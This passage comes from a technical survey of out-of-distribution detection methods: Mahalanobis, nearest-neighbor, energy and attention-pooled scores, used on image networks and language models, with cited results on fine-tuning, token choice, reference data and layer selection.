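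Classification accuracy does not predict these differences well. The large transformer with an FPR95 of 25.3% classified 83.6% of ImageNet images correctly. DeiT3, a smaller transformer trained only on ImageNet, had almost the same accuracy (83.5%) but an FPR95 of 43.3%.

However, SSB-Hard takes its categories from ImageNet-21K, so networks trained on that collection had probably already learned many of the "unfamiliar" classes. Such classes are OOD relative to the reference data but not relative to the network's full training data. This may explain part of the improvement, though with the large transformer 60.7% of SSB-Hard images still passed as familiar, compared with 2.8% of iNaturalist images.

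### What fine-tuning on ImageNet changes

Janiak and colleagues also tested networks that had never been fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes. They still fitted the class means and covariance to ImageNet's training images. For these networks, the relative Mahalanobis score made a large difference. The table again shows the average FPR95 over five datasets.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
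|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K only | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA02, ImageNet-21K only | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| DINOv2, no fine-tuning | 33.8% | 41.4% |

For the first two families, fine-tuning and the relative score seem to have much the same effect, which fits Ren and colleagues' conjecture that fine-tuning leaves little for the relative score to subtract. For EVA02, the relative score even worked slightly better before fine-tuning than after.

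DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, is an exception because the relative score made its detection worse. It already did better than most of the fine-tuned networks with the plain score, so subtracting the shared part probably removed useful information. Zhang and colleagues had also found that DINOv2, with only a final classification layer trained on top, beat a fully supervised vision transformer of the same size in all their OOD comparisons.

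### Predicting success from familiar images

Janiak and colleagues found two properties of a network's activations on familiar images that together predict whether the Mahalanobis score will work on that network. A developer can therefore check in advance, without any OOD images.

The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, $m$, the number of directions in which activations vary within a small neighborhood. It can be far smaller than the length of the activation vector. If nearby points lie along a curve, doubling the radius of a neighborhood doubles the number of points in it. If they lie on a surface, it quadruples the number, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies the number by $2^m$. The distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to a point's nearest neighbors therefore reveal the dimension:

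$$\frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}$$

Janiak and colleagues use 50 neighbors and average the result over the dataset. The data around a point look one-dimensional if the 50th neighbor is twice as far away as the 25th, and about ten-dimensional if it is only 7% farther away.

The second property is how unevenly activations spread around their class means. The within-class covariance has one variance for each of its main directions. Sorting these variances from largest to smallest and fitting a straight line to their logarithms gives a slope $s$. A steep slope means the variance falls quickly from one direction to the next. With 768 directions, even a drop of 1% per direction makes the first variance about 2,000 times the last.

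Across networks and all the Mahalanobis variants, lower values of the product $m\,|s|$ were associated with lower FPR95, meaning better detection. The slope's role is easier to explain than that of the dimensionality. Because the Mahalanobis score divides by the variance in each direction, a steep slope makes the scores of familiar images depend heavily on the direction in which they deviate. The more these scores vary, the more they overlap with those of OOD images.

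Janiak and colleagues tested this account by changing parts of the calculation. Rotating the deviations at random kept their lengths the same but greatly changed the part of the score that depends on direction. Giving every image the same average mix of directions removed the variation in that part. These tests support the explanation for why scores vary among familiar images, but they don't show that reducing the variation always improves detection.

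Across networks, a lower value of the product $m\,|s|$ is better. To choose $\beta$ for a single network, however, Janiak and colleagues look for the most pronounced peak or dip in the curve of $m\,|s|$ against $\beta$, which is usually a peak. They warn that the relation between networks need not hold within one. The product is a reasonable way to shortlist networks before any OOD data is available, but its theoretical basis is incomplete.

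### Does near-OOD detection need fine-tuning?

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan argued in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that fine-tuning a large pretrained vision transformer on the familiar classes was important for good near-OOD detection. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found the same year that fine-tuning brought the plain Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.94 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

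Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, revisited this with newer networks. They left the networks frozen, meaning that they did not change any weights, and used no class labels. Their experiments cover 59 pairings of a network with a task, 51 on images and 8 on text. They compared two very different detectors:

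- The label-free Mahalanobis score is global. It fits one Gaussian to all the familiar activations.
- ReSCOPED is local. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the familiar activations and uses it to estimate how their density $p$ changes around a point.

ReSCOPED computes the ratio

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p(z)}$$

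The numerator measures how steeply the log-density rises at $z$, and the denominator measures how strongly it curves. For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, the ratio is $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$, which is close to 1 for typical points. Real activations have a different typical value, so ReSCOPED learns the usual range of $T$ from familiar inputs and gives a high score to inputs outside it.

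On the same CIFAR-100 task, ReSCOPED had an AUROC of 0.943 with the large version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Ren and colleagues had achieved about the same AUROC with fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues' finding seems to have been correct for the networks of its time, but better pretraining can now do much of what fine-tuning did.

Barkley and colleagues also used OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet-200, which is harder. The table gives the average AUROC on SSB-Hard and NINCO.

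| DINOv3 size | Label-free Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 |

Both detectors improve as the network grows, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less in larger networks because the activations are arranged so that even a simple score can separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

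The evidence that detection improves with network size is stronger than the evidence that the gap between the two detectors closes. The gap shrinks over only three sizes, and the better detector changes twice. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the two detectors were already tied on the smallest network, and both rose from 0.86 to 0.97 as the network grew. Not every task improved. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.997 to 0.983 between the small and the large network. The study tested only two detectors, so it doesn't show whether nearest-neighbor or energy scores would converge in the same way.

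Frozen features used without labels don't always beat an ordinary classifier. On the same ImageNet-200 test, Zhang and colleagues found that MSP on a supervised ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.83. The label-free Mahalanobis score beat that only with the large DINOv3.

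## How are the scores applied to language models?

A language model produces many activations for each input, so a developer must choose which ones to score and which texts to compare them with. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor formulas then work as they do for images. MSP and energy are harder to transfer because they depend on the logits, which in a language model score possible next tokens rather than classes.

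### What changes from an image classifier

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes an activation vector for every token. A model with 32 layers that reads a 500-token prompt produces 16,000 vectors, while most image detectors use one vector from the penultimate layer. Experiments on text also mostly use one of the last layers, but researchers still have to choose which tokens' vectors to use.

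A model that writes free text also has no short list of classes. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, point out that good detectors for classifiers usually measure the distance to each class separately, which is impossible without such a list. The label-free Mahalanobis score and the nearest-neighbor score can still be used because neither needs classes.

The model does have logits, but it has one for each token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and it computes a new set for every token it writes. Darrin and colleagues adapt the energy score by averaging it over the $L$ tokens of the response:

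$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\sum_i e^{\ell_{t,i}}$$

Here $\ell_{t,i}$ is the logit of vocabulary token $i$ at step $t$. They average MSP in the same way. A low MSP is weaker evidence of unfamiliar input for a language model than for a classifier, because many different words can be good continuations. For example, one token should get nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is", while hundreds share it after "My favorite food is", although both are ordinary English.

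Finally, *LUNA* (2023), which presents a framework for analyzing language models, notes that their training data is often either inaccessible or too large to explore.

### Which tokens to score

The scores are usually computed from the activation of one token or from the average over all tokens. In BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, every token's activation can depend on the whole text, so even the first token's activation can represent it. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found almost identical results with RoBERTa's first token and with the average. In models that write text from left to right, each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt.

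Training can also make one token's activations more useful for detection. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares Mahalanobis scores computed from the last token's activations and from the average or largest value in each dimension across tokens. The last token of a guard model, which is fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, clearly worked best. This is probably because guard models usually compute their label from that token.

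Averaging can hide a few odd tokens. Suppose an activation is a single number that varies independently between familiar tokens, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A 200-token prompt contains four odd tokens with a value of 5, and the others average 0. The prompt's average is $4 \cdot 5/200 = 0.1$. Averages of 200 familiar tokens have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$, so this prompt is only 1.4 standard deviations from normal and would probably pass as familiar. In a 20-token prompt, the same four tokens would move the average by 4.5 standard deviations.

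Taking the largest value instead would catch the long prompt, since fewer than 5% of familiar 200-token prompts would contain a value beyond 3.7 in either direction. But a rare name or a typo could also produce a large value. Darrin and colleagues tried the minimum and maximum for scores computed from output probabilities and got no interesting results.

Averaging can also fail when every token is unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate the two groups.

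A detector can avoid averaging across tokens if each token position has a fixed role. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) monitors robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into actions. It fits a separate mean and covariance for each token position and takes the largest Mahalanobis distance. In ordinary prose, a token's position doesn't determine its role, so there is less reason to compare it only with tokens at the same position.

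The developer must also choose whether to score the prompt or the response. Scoring the prompt lets the system stop before the model writes anything. Scoring the response takes longer, but it uses the activations the model computes while answering.

### Choosing the reference data

Developers who don't have the original training corpus can use a smaller set of texts that represents what they consider normal. The fine-tuning data is a convenient choice because they usually have it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the training set of a guard model, which is labeled safe or unsafe, so it can apply the original Mahalanobis score with class means. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) builds its Mahalanobis detector without labels, using text from the relevant domain.

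The reference set has to be large enough for the chosen score. If each prompt gives one activation of 4,096 numbers, a test suite of 500 prompts is too small for the plain Mahalanobis score, so the developer would need shrinkage, fewer dimensions or the nearest-neighbor score. The reference texts should also have the same format as the texts in deployment, or the detector may flag a new system prompt instead of an unusual request.

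Another approach is to train a classifier on generated examples of unfamiliar text. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, had a language model write the examples and gave the classifier an extra OOD class. They compared it with MSP and energy scores from an ordinary toxic-comment classifier built on Llama-2 13B. On math problems, the AUROC was 0.41 for MSP, 0.55 for energy and 1.00 for the classifier with the extra class. On ToxiGen, another dataset about toxic language, the AUROCs were 0.66, 0.69 and 0.97. But they trained a separate classifier for each OOD dataset, so the results apply best to kinds of unfamiliar text that a developer can anticipate.

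### Detecting requests a chatbot doesn't know

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort chatbot requests into known intents, such as sending a text message. They then tested whether the scores could detect requests that fit none of these intents.

| Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
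|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The Mahalanobis score was better on all three datasets, though many of the unknown requests were easy to detect. On CLINC150, MSP had an AUROC of 0.915 even with a classifier that only counts how often each word appears.

Fine-tuning arranged RoBERTa's activations in a way that suits the Mahalanobis score. The mean activations for CLINC150's 150 intents were almost at right angles and nearly equal in length, and most requests were close to the mean of their intent. Familiar requests therefore varied mainly in about 150 directions, and unknown requests stood out in the others. The activations did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

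The remaining errors often involved requests closely related to known intents. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages but none for reading them, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar. Some apparent errors were labeling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast that was labeled unknown even though the dataset has a weather intent.

### Is fine-tuning needed?

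Uppaal and colleagues tested RoBERTa without any fine-tuning. Their reference data was 20 Newsgroups, which contains posts on twenty topics, and the OOD texts came from seven other datasets, including movie reviews and image captions. With the Mahalanobis score, FPR95 was 0% on six datasets and 1.2% on the seventh. After standard fine-tuning on the twenty topics, FPR95 rose to between 9% and 29%.

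The result was the opposite when the unfamiliar texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news items by category and treated some categories as familiar and the rest as OOD:

| Network | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no fine-tuning | 0.550 | 0.816 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the familiar categories | 0.877 | 0.925 |

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa placed each dataset in its own compact cluster, which made other datasets easy to detect but mixed the categories within a dataset. Fine-tuning split the cluster by category. Texts from other datasets then often landed between the new clusters, where they were harder to distinguish from familiar texts. Longer fine-tuning made detection worse. In one test with another dataset as OOD, the AUROC fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten.

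Larger models reduce but do not eliminate the need for fine-tuning. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's activation. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on texts from other datasets at every model size. On banking requests with unknown intents, its FPR95 was 57% for the smallest model, 41% and 47% for the middle two, and 26% for the largest. Fine-tuning improved detection of these requests. Detection worsened less as training continued when the researchers trained the models to write the class name as text instead of adding a classification layer.

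Liu, Zhan and colleagues computed MSP and energy from only the logits of the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive". Without fine-tuning, the energy score's AUROC for detecting texts from other datasets was between 0.37 and 0.65. Such low values are expected, because the models had not been trained to answer with those names.

### When one Gaussian covers several clusters

Darrin and colleagues plotted the activations of translation models and found that even the familiar data formed several clusters. A single Gaussian fits such data badly, since unfamiliar texts can fall between the clusters.

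Their own method, RAINPROOF, uses the model's next-token probabilities instead of its activations. One version needs no reference data and measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. The other averages the probabilities over a response and finds the most similar average among reference texts. This second version works like a nearest-neighbor score, so it can handle several clusters. The table gives AUROCs for translation models on texts in another language or subject area, and for a chatbot on other kinds of dialogue.

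| Score | Other language | Other subject area | Other dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| RAINPROOF, no reference | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| RAINPROOF, with reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The Mahalanobis score did well on other languages and dialogues even though the Gaussian fit poorly. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the clusters, because RAINPROOF replaces both the Gaussian and the activations.

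### Learning how to combine the tokens

AP-OOD keeps the activations but replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. It starts from the Mahalanobis distance of the average activation $\bar z$, written as a sum over directions:

$$\sum_j \left(w_j^\top \bar z - w_j^\top \mu\right)^2$$

Each $w_j$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix divided by the standard deviation along it. AP-OOD instead learns the vectors $w_j$ from familiar texts and uses a different average for each of them:

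$$\bar z_j = \sum_s \alpha_{js} z_s, \qquad \alpha_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{\beta w_j^\top z_{r}}}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of token $s$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favor tokens with a large value of $w_j^\top z_s$. If four tokens have values of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the plain average is 1, but with $\beta = 1$ the weighted average is about 3.8. AP-OOD also replaces $\mu$ with the reference tokens pooled in the same way. It does not change the language model.

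Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarizes BBC news and on an English-to-French translation model. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores used plain averages, following Ren and colleagues' method for text generation. Perplexity is high when the model gives low probability to the words it writes. The figures are averages over four OOD datasets for summarization and eight for translation.

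| Text and score | Summarization, AUROC | Summarization, FPR95 | Translation, AUROC | Translation, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.884 | 39.7% | 0.710 | 80.5% |
| Input, nearest neighbor | 0.804 | 60.6% | 0.710 | 80.3% |
| Input, AP-OOD | 0.989 | 4.7% | 0.748 | 75.3% |
| Output, perplexity | 0.638 | 63.2% | 0.723 | 77.1% |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.860 | 41.5% | 0.715 | 84.3% |
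| Output, nearest neighbor | 0.885 | 39.0% | 0.744 | 81.1% |
| Output, AP-OOD | 0.964 | 16.3% | 0.774 | 70.4% |

The largest gain was on news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which resembles the BBC articles. When computed on the input, the Mahalanobis score missed 92% of these articles, while AP-OOD missed 13%. On translation, every method still missed most of the OOD texts. Perplexity was more competitive there, probably because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries, so low probability is a clearer sign that the text is OOD.

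The weighting accounts for much of the improvement on summarization. The average FPR95 on inputs was 58.6% with $\beta = 0$, which gives every token equal weight, and 5.9% with $\beta = 0.5$. It's less clear that AP-OOD works by finding a few odd tokens, because when Hofmann and colleagues inspected the weights on some OOD outputs, they could rarely trace the unfamiliarity to particular tokens. They also used outside web text to help choose the settings, so the method was tuned with some OOD examples, though not trained on them.

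### What is unfamiliar to a model that has read almost everything?

For a general-purpose model, the same input can be familiar or unfamiliar depending on the reference data. Suppose a bank fine-tunes the model on English customer requests and tests it in English and Spanish. A mortgage question in Spanish fits the task and resembles some of the test prompts, but its language differs from that of the fine-tuning data. A request for a poem is outside the task, even though the model probably saw thousands of poems in its original training.

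Darrin and colleagues mostly used specialized translation models because it is hard to say which languages are OOD for a multilingual one. They made an exception for BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose developers had not deliberately trained it on German. When they treated German as OOD, the AUROC was 0.66 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.51 for energy and 0.71 for the best version of RAINPROOF.

Comparing inputs with the entire training corpus is difficult even when the corpus is public. Hofmann and colleagues tried it with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The five OOD datasets included posts from the forum 4chan, company reports and clinical notes. The average AUROC was 0.68 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.65 for nearest neighbor, 0.78 for perplexity and 0.87 for AP-OOD. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.35 on the 4chan posts, which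 means they usually scored as more familiar than text from the Pile. A single Gaussian fitted to such varied data covers a wide region, and some of the "unfamiliar" texts probably resemble parts of the corpus.

Hofmann and colleagues also note that large language models go through several training phases, so it is unclear which distribution should count as familiar. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by asking a narrower question and choosing reference data to match. Task data helps detect requests the product was not meant to handle, fine-tuning data helps detect inputs unlike those that shaped the model's final behavior, and a test suite helps detect inputs unlike anything the developer has checked.

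Test suites often combine several benchmarks, and each may form its own cluster, as the datasets did in RoBERTa. The nearest-neighbor score, or a Mahalanobis score with a separate mean for each benchmark, is then a safer starting point than one Gaussian for the whole suite.

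## Which layer should be scored?

The best layer depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the reference data. The last layers usually work well for detecting new kinds of objects. Noise, unusual textures and images from a different type of scanner often stand out more clearly in earlier layers. Developers seldom know which of these to expect, so several recent methods combine layers or choose among them without any OOD examples.

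### What a network discards on the way to its answer

Early layers of an image network respond to edges, colors and fine textures, and later layers combine these into parts and whole objects. Training encourages the network to discard information that doesn't help predict the right label. If a network classifies dogs equally well in clean and noisy photographs, its last layers probably produce similar activations for both. This helps classification but makes the noise hard to detect from those layers alone.

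In a convolutional network, a hidden layer produces many grids of numbers, each with one number per region of the image. Lee and colleagues averaged each grid to a single number and computed the Mahalanobis score from these averages at several depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Earlier layers often gave a higher AUROC than the last one on photographs of scenes, small ImageNet pictures and one type of adversarial image. Part of this advantage may come from resizing artifacts, since early layers respond to that kind of texture. Zhang and colleagues left out some older test sets because of similar artifacts.

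Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed the score after every operation in networks trained on chest X-rays. When they added artificial marks to the X-rays, gray squares were easiest to detect in earlier layers and white rings at a different depth. Tuning the layer weights for one mark worsened detection of the other.

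They then tested two real differences. One set of networks learned to recognize fluid around the lungs from scans without medical devices, and the OOD scans showed pacemakers. The other set learned the same task from men's scans, and the OOD scans came from women. The table gives the AUROCs.

| OOD scans | Network | Penultimate layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet-18 | 0.571 | 0.751 |
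| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.558 | 0.764 |
| Women | ResNet-18 | 0.556 | 0.722 |
| Women | VGG16 | 0.552 | 0.763 |

On the penultimate layer, the Mahalanobis score was slightly worse than MSP in all four cases. Anyone who tested only that layer would have concluded that the score hardly works on X-rays. But Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the best layer using the OOD scans, so the last column is an upper limit on what a single layer can achieve.

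The best depth also varies on ordinary photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) compared layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Close-ups of textures and corrupted images stood out most in earlier layers. The unfamiliar objects in NINCO stood out most in the final layer, as did artistic renderings of ImageNet's own classes, even though only their style is new. Knowing whether a shift is semantic or covariate therefore isn't enough to predict the best depth.

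An early layer is also more likely to flag blur and similar changes, which Zhang and colleagues want a detector to accept.

### Why some studies favor the final layer

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of seven kinds of image network and found that the final layer was the best single layer for most of them. Exceptions were rare and depended on the network. This seems to contradict the X-ray results, but the two studies used different scores.

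Meza De la Jara and colleagues measured confidence at each layer by passing its activations through the network's output layer, which was trained only on the final activations. In several networks, this gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes at the early layers. The method may therefore miss an unfamiliar texture even when an early layer responds strongly to it. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores avoid this problem because they compare a layer's activations with reference activations from the same layer.

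The score can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) also used confidence and found that earlier layers worked better than the final one on two kinds of medical image. They tested vision-language models, which place images and text in a common space. Such a model can compare an image with written descriptions of the familiar classes, and it is more confident when one description fits clearly better than the others. Early layers worked best on microscope images of tumor tissue, and middle layers on brain scans. Fine texture matters more in tissue images and overall anatomy matters more in brain scans, which may explain the difference.

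Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding intermediate layers improved the nearest-neighbor score but sometimes worsened the relative Mahalanobis score, even though both scores use distances. This may be because early activations differ little between classes, so the subtraction in the relative score cancels most of the information about unusual textures.

The energy score is harder to interpret in a hidden layer. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied its formula to the activations $z_{l,i}$ of each layer $l$:

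$$E_l(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_{l,i}}$$

The largest activations dominate this sum, but ordinary training does not ensure that they are larger for familiar images in every layer. Some layers separated the two groups well but gave OOD images lower energy, so the score ranked those images as more familiar. Guglielmo and Masana reversed the score for those layers, so an AUROC of 0.1 would count as 0.9.

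The best hidden layer beat the logits in 16 of 24 tests, which covered near-OOD and far-OOD images for four reference datasets and three types of network. Six of its eight losses were on near-OOD images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it beat the logits for all 19 types of corruption. For fog, scoring the hidden layer instead of the logits raised the AUROC from 0.713 to 0.967.

### How hindsight inflates the results

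Guglielmo and Masana choose the layer using knowledge of which test images are OOD, which a real detector would not have. They call this choice an oracle and use it to measure how much information the hidden layers contain.

Picking the best of many layers inflates the result even when no layer is better than the others. Suppose 50 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 50 measurements will be about 0.82 on average. This effect is small with large test sets, where a bigger problem is that an oracle can choose a different layer for each kind of OOD image, while a deployed detector has to use the same rule for all of them.

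Guglielmo and Masana also tried to avoid using the oracle. They listed each image's energies from all layers and computed a nearest-neighbor or Mahalanobis score on these lists. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Energy of the best hidden layer, chosen by oracle | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| Energies of all layers, nearest neighbor | 0.851 | 0.890 |
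| Energies of all layers, Mahalanobis | 0.665 | 0.876 |

Without the oracle, both combinations did worse than the logits alone. The hidden layers contained useful information, but these methods couldn't extract it unless the right layer was already known.

Training can make the hidden layers more consistent. Guglielmo and Masana applied the energy penalty for outliers to every convolutional layer and raised the far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.849 to 0.985, but classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. Their baseline was trained without outliers, so some of the gain may come from the outliers rather than from using more layers.

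Tuning on OOD examples has a similar effect to using an oracle. Lee and colleagues' detector sometimes did much worse when they tuned it on adversarial images instead. It is fairer to choose the layer using one collection of OOD examples and report results on others that are unlike it.

### Three ways to combine layers

A developer can combine layers instead of choosing one. The simplest method is a weighted sum of layer scores, which Lee and colleagues used. Without OOD examples to set the weights, a developer can weight all layers equally, but layers that detect OOD inputs poorly then weaken the combined score. When detecting pacemakers with the ResNet-18, Anthony and Kamnitsas raised the AUROC of an equally weighted sum from 0.645 to 0.714 by leaving out the penultimate layer.

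*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a weight for each layer of a transformer, blends the activations themselves into one vector, and measures a single Mahalanobis distance for that vector. *MM++* (Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) scales the activation of each chosen layer to length 1, as in the Mahalanobis++ method of Müller and Hein, and joins the results end to end in one long vector. It then computes one distance, using a covariance matrix that also includes how activations in different layers vary together.

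To see how the three methods differ, suppose two layers each produce one number. On familiar inputs, both numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The table gives squared Mahalanobis distances for two new inputs.

| Activations in the two layers | Sum of distances | Distance of the average | Joint distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
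| 1.5 and −1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 45 |

The values 1.5 and −1.5 are each unremarkable, but together they are very unusual. The sum gives both inputs the same score, and averaging makes the unusual one look perfectly typical, so only the joint distance detects it. With hundreds of activations per layer, complete cancellation is unlikely, but mixing layers can still remove some of the differences between them.

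The joint distance needs more reference data. Two layers with 768 activations each require a covariance matrix with about 1.2 million distinct entries, four times as many as one layer requires. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is therefore important. Using it instead of a pseudoinverse raised the AUROC of MM++ on corrupted images from 0.761 to 0.844 for a vision transformer.

Another option is to use several detectors and flag an input if any of them does. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the ResNet-18 into four consecutive parts and built one detector for each. They standardized each part's layer scores before adding them, so that no layer would dominate. For pacemakers, the AUROC rose from 0.619 in the first part to 0.761 in the last. The useful information was late in the network, though not in the penultimate layer.

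Using several detectors increases false alarms. If four detectors each have a false alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, together they flag 18.5% of familiar inputs. A rate of 1.25% per detector keeps the total at or below 5% even if the errors are not independent. Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for good thresholds using the pacemaker scans and the women's scans. The four detectors then had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on familiar and OOD scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. Since the search used the OOD scans, 71.4% is again an upper limit.

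### Choosing layers from familiar data alone

Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose layers by how tightly the scores of familiar images cluster. They take a set of layers that includes the final one, average the confidence across those layers for each familiar image, and sort the results into a histogram. If a share $p_b$ of the images falls into bin $b$, the entropy of the histogram is

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

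The entropy is 0 if all images fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly. The method tries many sets of layers and keeps the set with the lowest entropy. With CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, the method reduced the average FPR95 on four OOD datasets from 42.3% to 30.7%. Most of the gain came from textures, where the FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5%. On one collection of scenes, the FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. In separate tests of averaging over layers, ordinary supervised vision transformers hardly benefited.

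Low entropy is an unreliable guide because it depends only on the familiar images. A layer that gave every image the same confidence would have an entropy of 0, although it could not detect anything. Rai and colleagues also found that, with fewer than 1,000 familiar brain scans, changing the number of histogram bins could lower the AUROC by up to 19.3 points. They therefore average the entropy over five histograms with between 4 and 64 bins. The table compares the AUROCs of the final layer with those of both selection methods.

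| Model and OOD images | Final layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, near | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, far | 0.843 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, near | 0.552 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, far | 0.086 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, near | 0.527 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, far | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
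| BioMedCLIP, brain, near | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.973 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, far | 0.490 | 0.607 | 1.000 |

Five histograms beat the final layer in seven of the eight tests, sometimes by a very large margin. But the near-OOD brain images are CT scans and the familiar ones are MRI scans, and the two kinds look very different even to a person. The near-OOD tissue images are harder. On those, the best result was barely above chance, and BioMedCLIP did worse with the selected layers than with the final one.

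MM++ selects layers by their covariance instead of their scores. Let $\bar\lambda_i$ be the share of a layer's within-class variance that lies along its $i$-th main direction, and $d_l$ the number of activations in layer $l$. The method computes

$$H_l = -\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i, \qquad \Delta_l = \frac{H_{l-1}}{d_{l-1}} - \frac{H_l}{d_l}$$

With four directions, $H_l$ is 1.39 if they have equal variance but 0.17 if one direction has 97% of the variance. A large $\Delta_l$ marks a layer where variation suddenly becomes concentrated in fewer directions. MM++ combines the penultimate layer with the layer that has the largest $\Delta_l$.

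On a vision transformer with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, MM++ averaged an AUROC of 0.922 across five OOD datasets, compared with 0.898 for Mahalanobis++. X-Mahalanobis reached 0.943 but required about 29 hours of fine-tuning, while MM++ took 55 seconds to prepare.

Hossain and colleagues also tested 33 networks on images that show ImageNet's classes in altered form. They call these images near-OOD, although only the appearance changes, not the class. MM++ had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 22 networks. On the eight networks from the DeiT3 family, the two methods differed by at most half a point, and Mahalanobis++ usually scored higher. Hossain and colleagues suggest that DeiT3's training makes the intermediate layers similar to the last one, so that using them adds little information.

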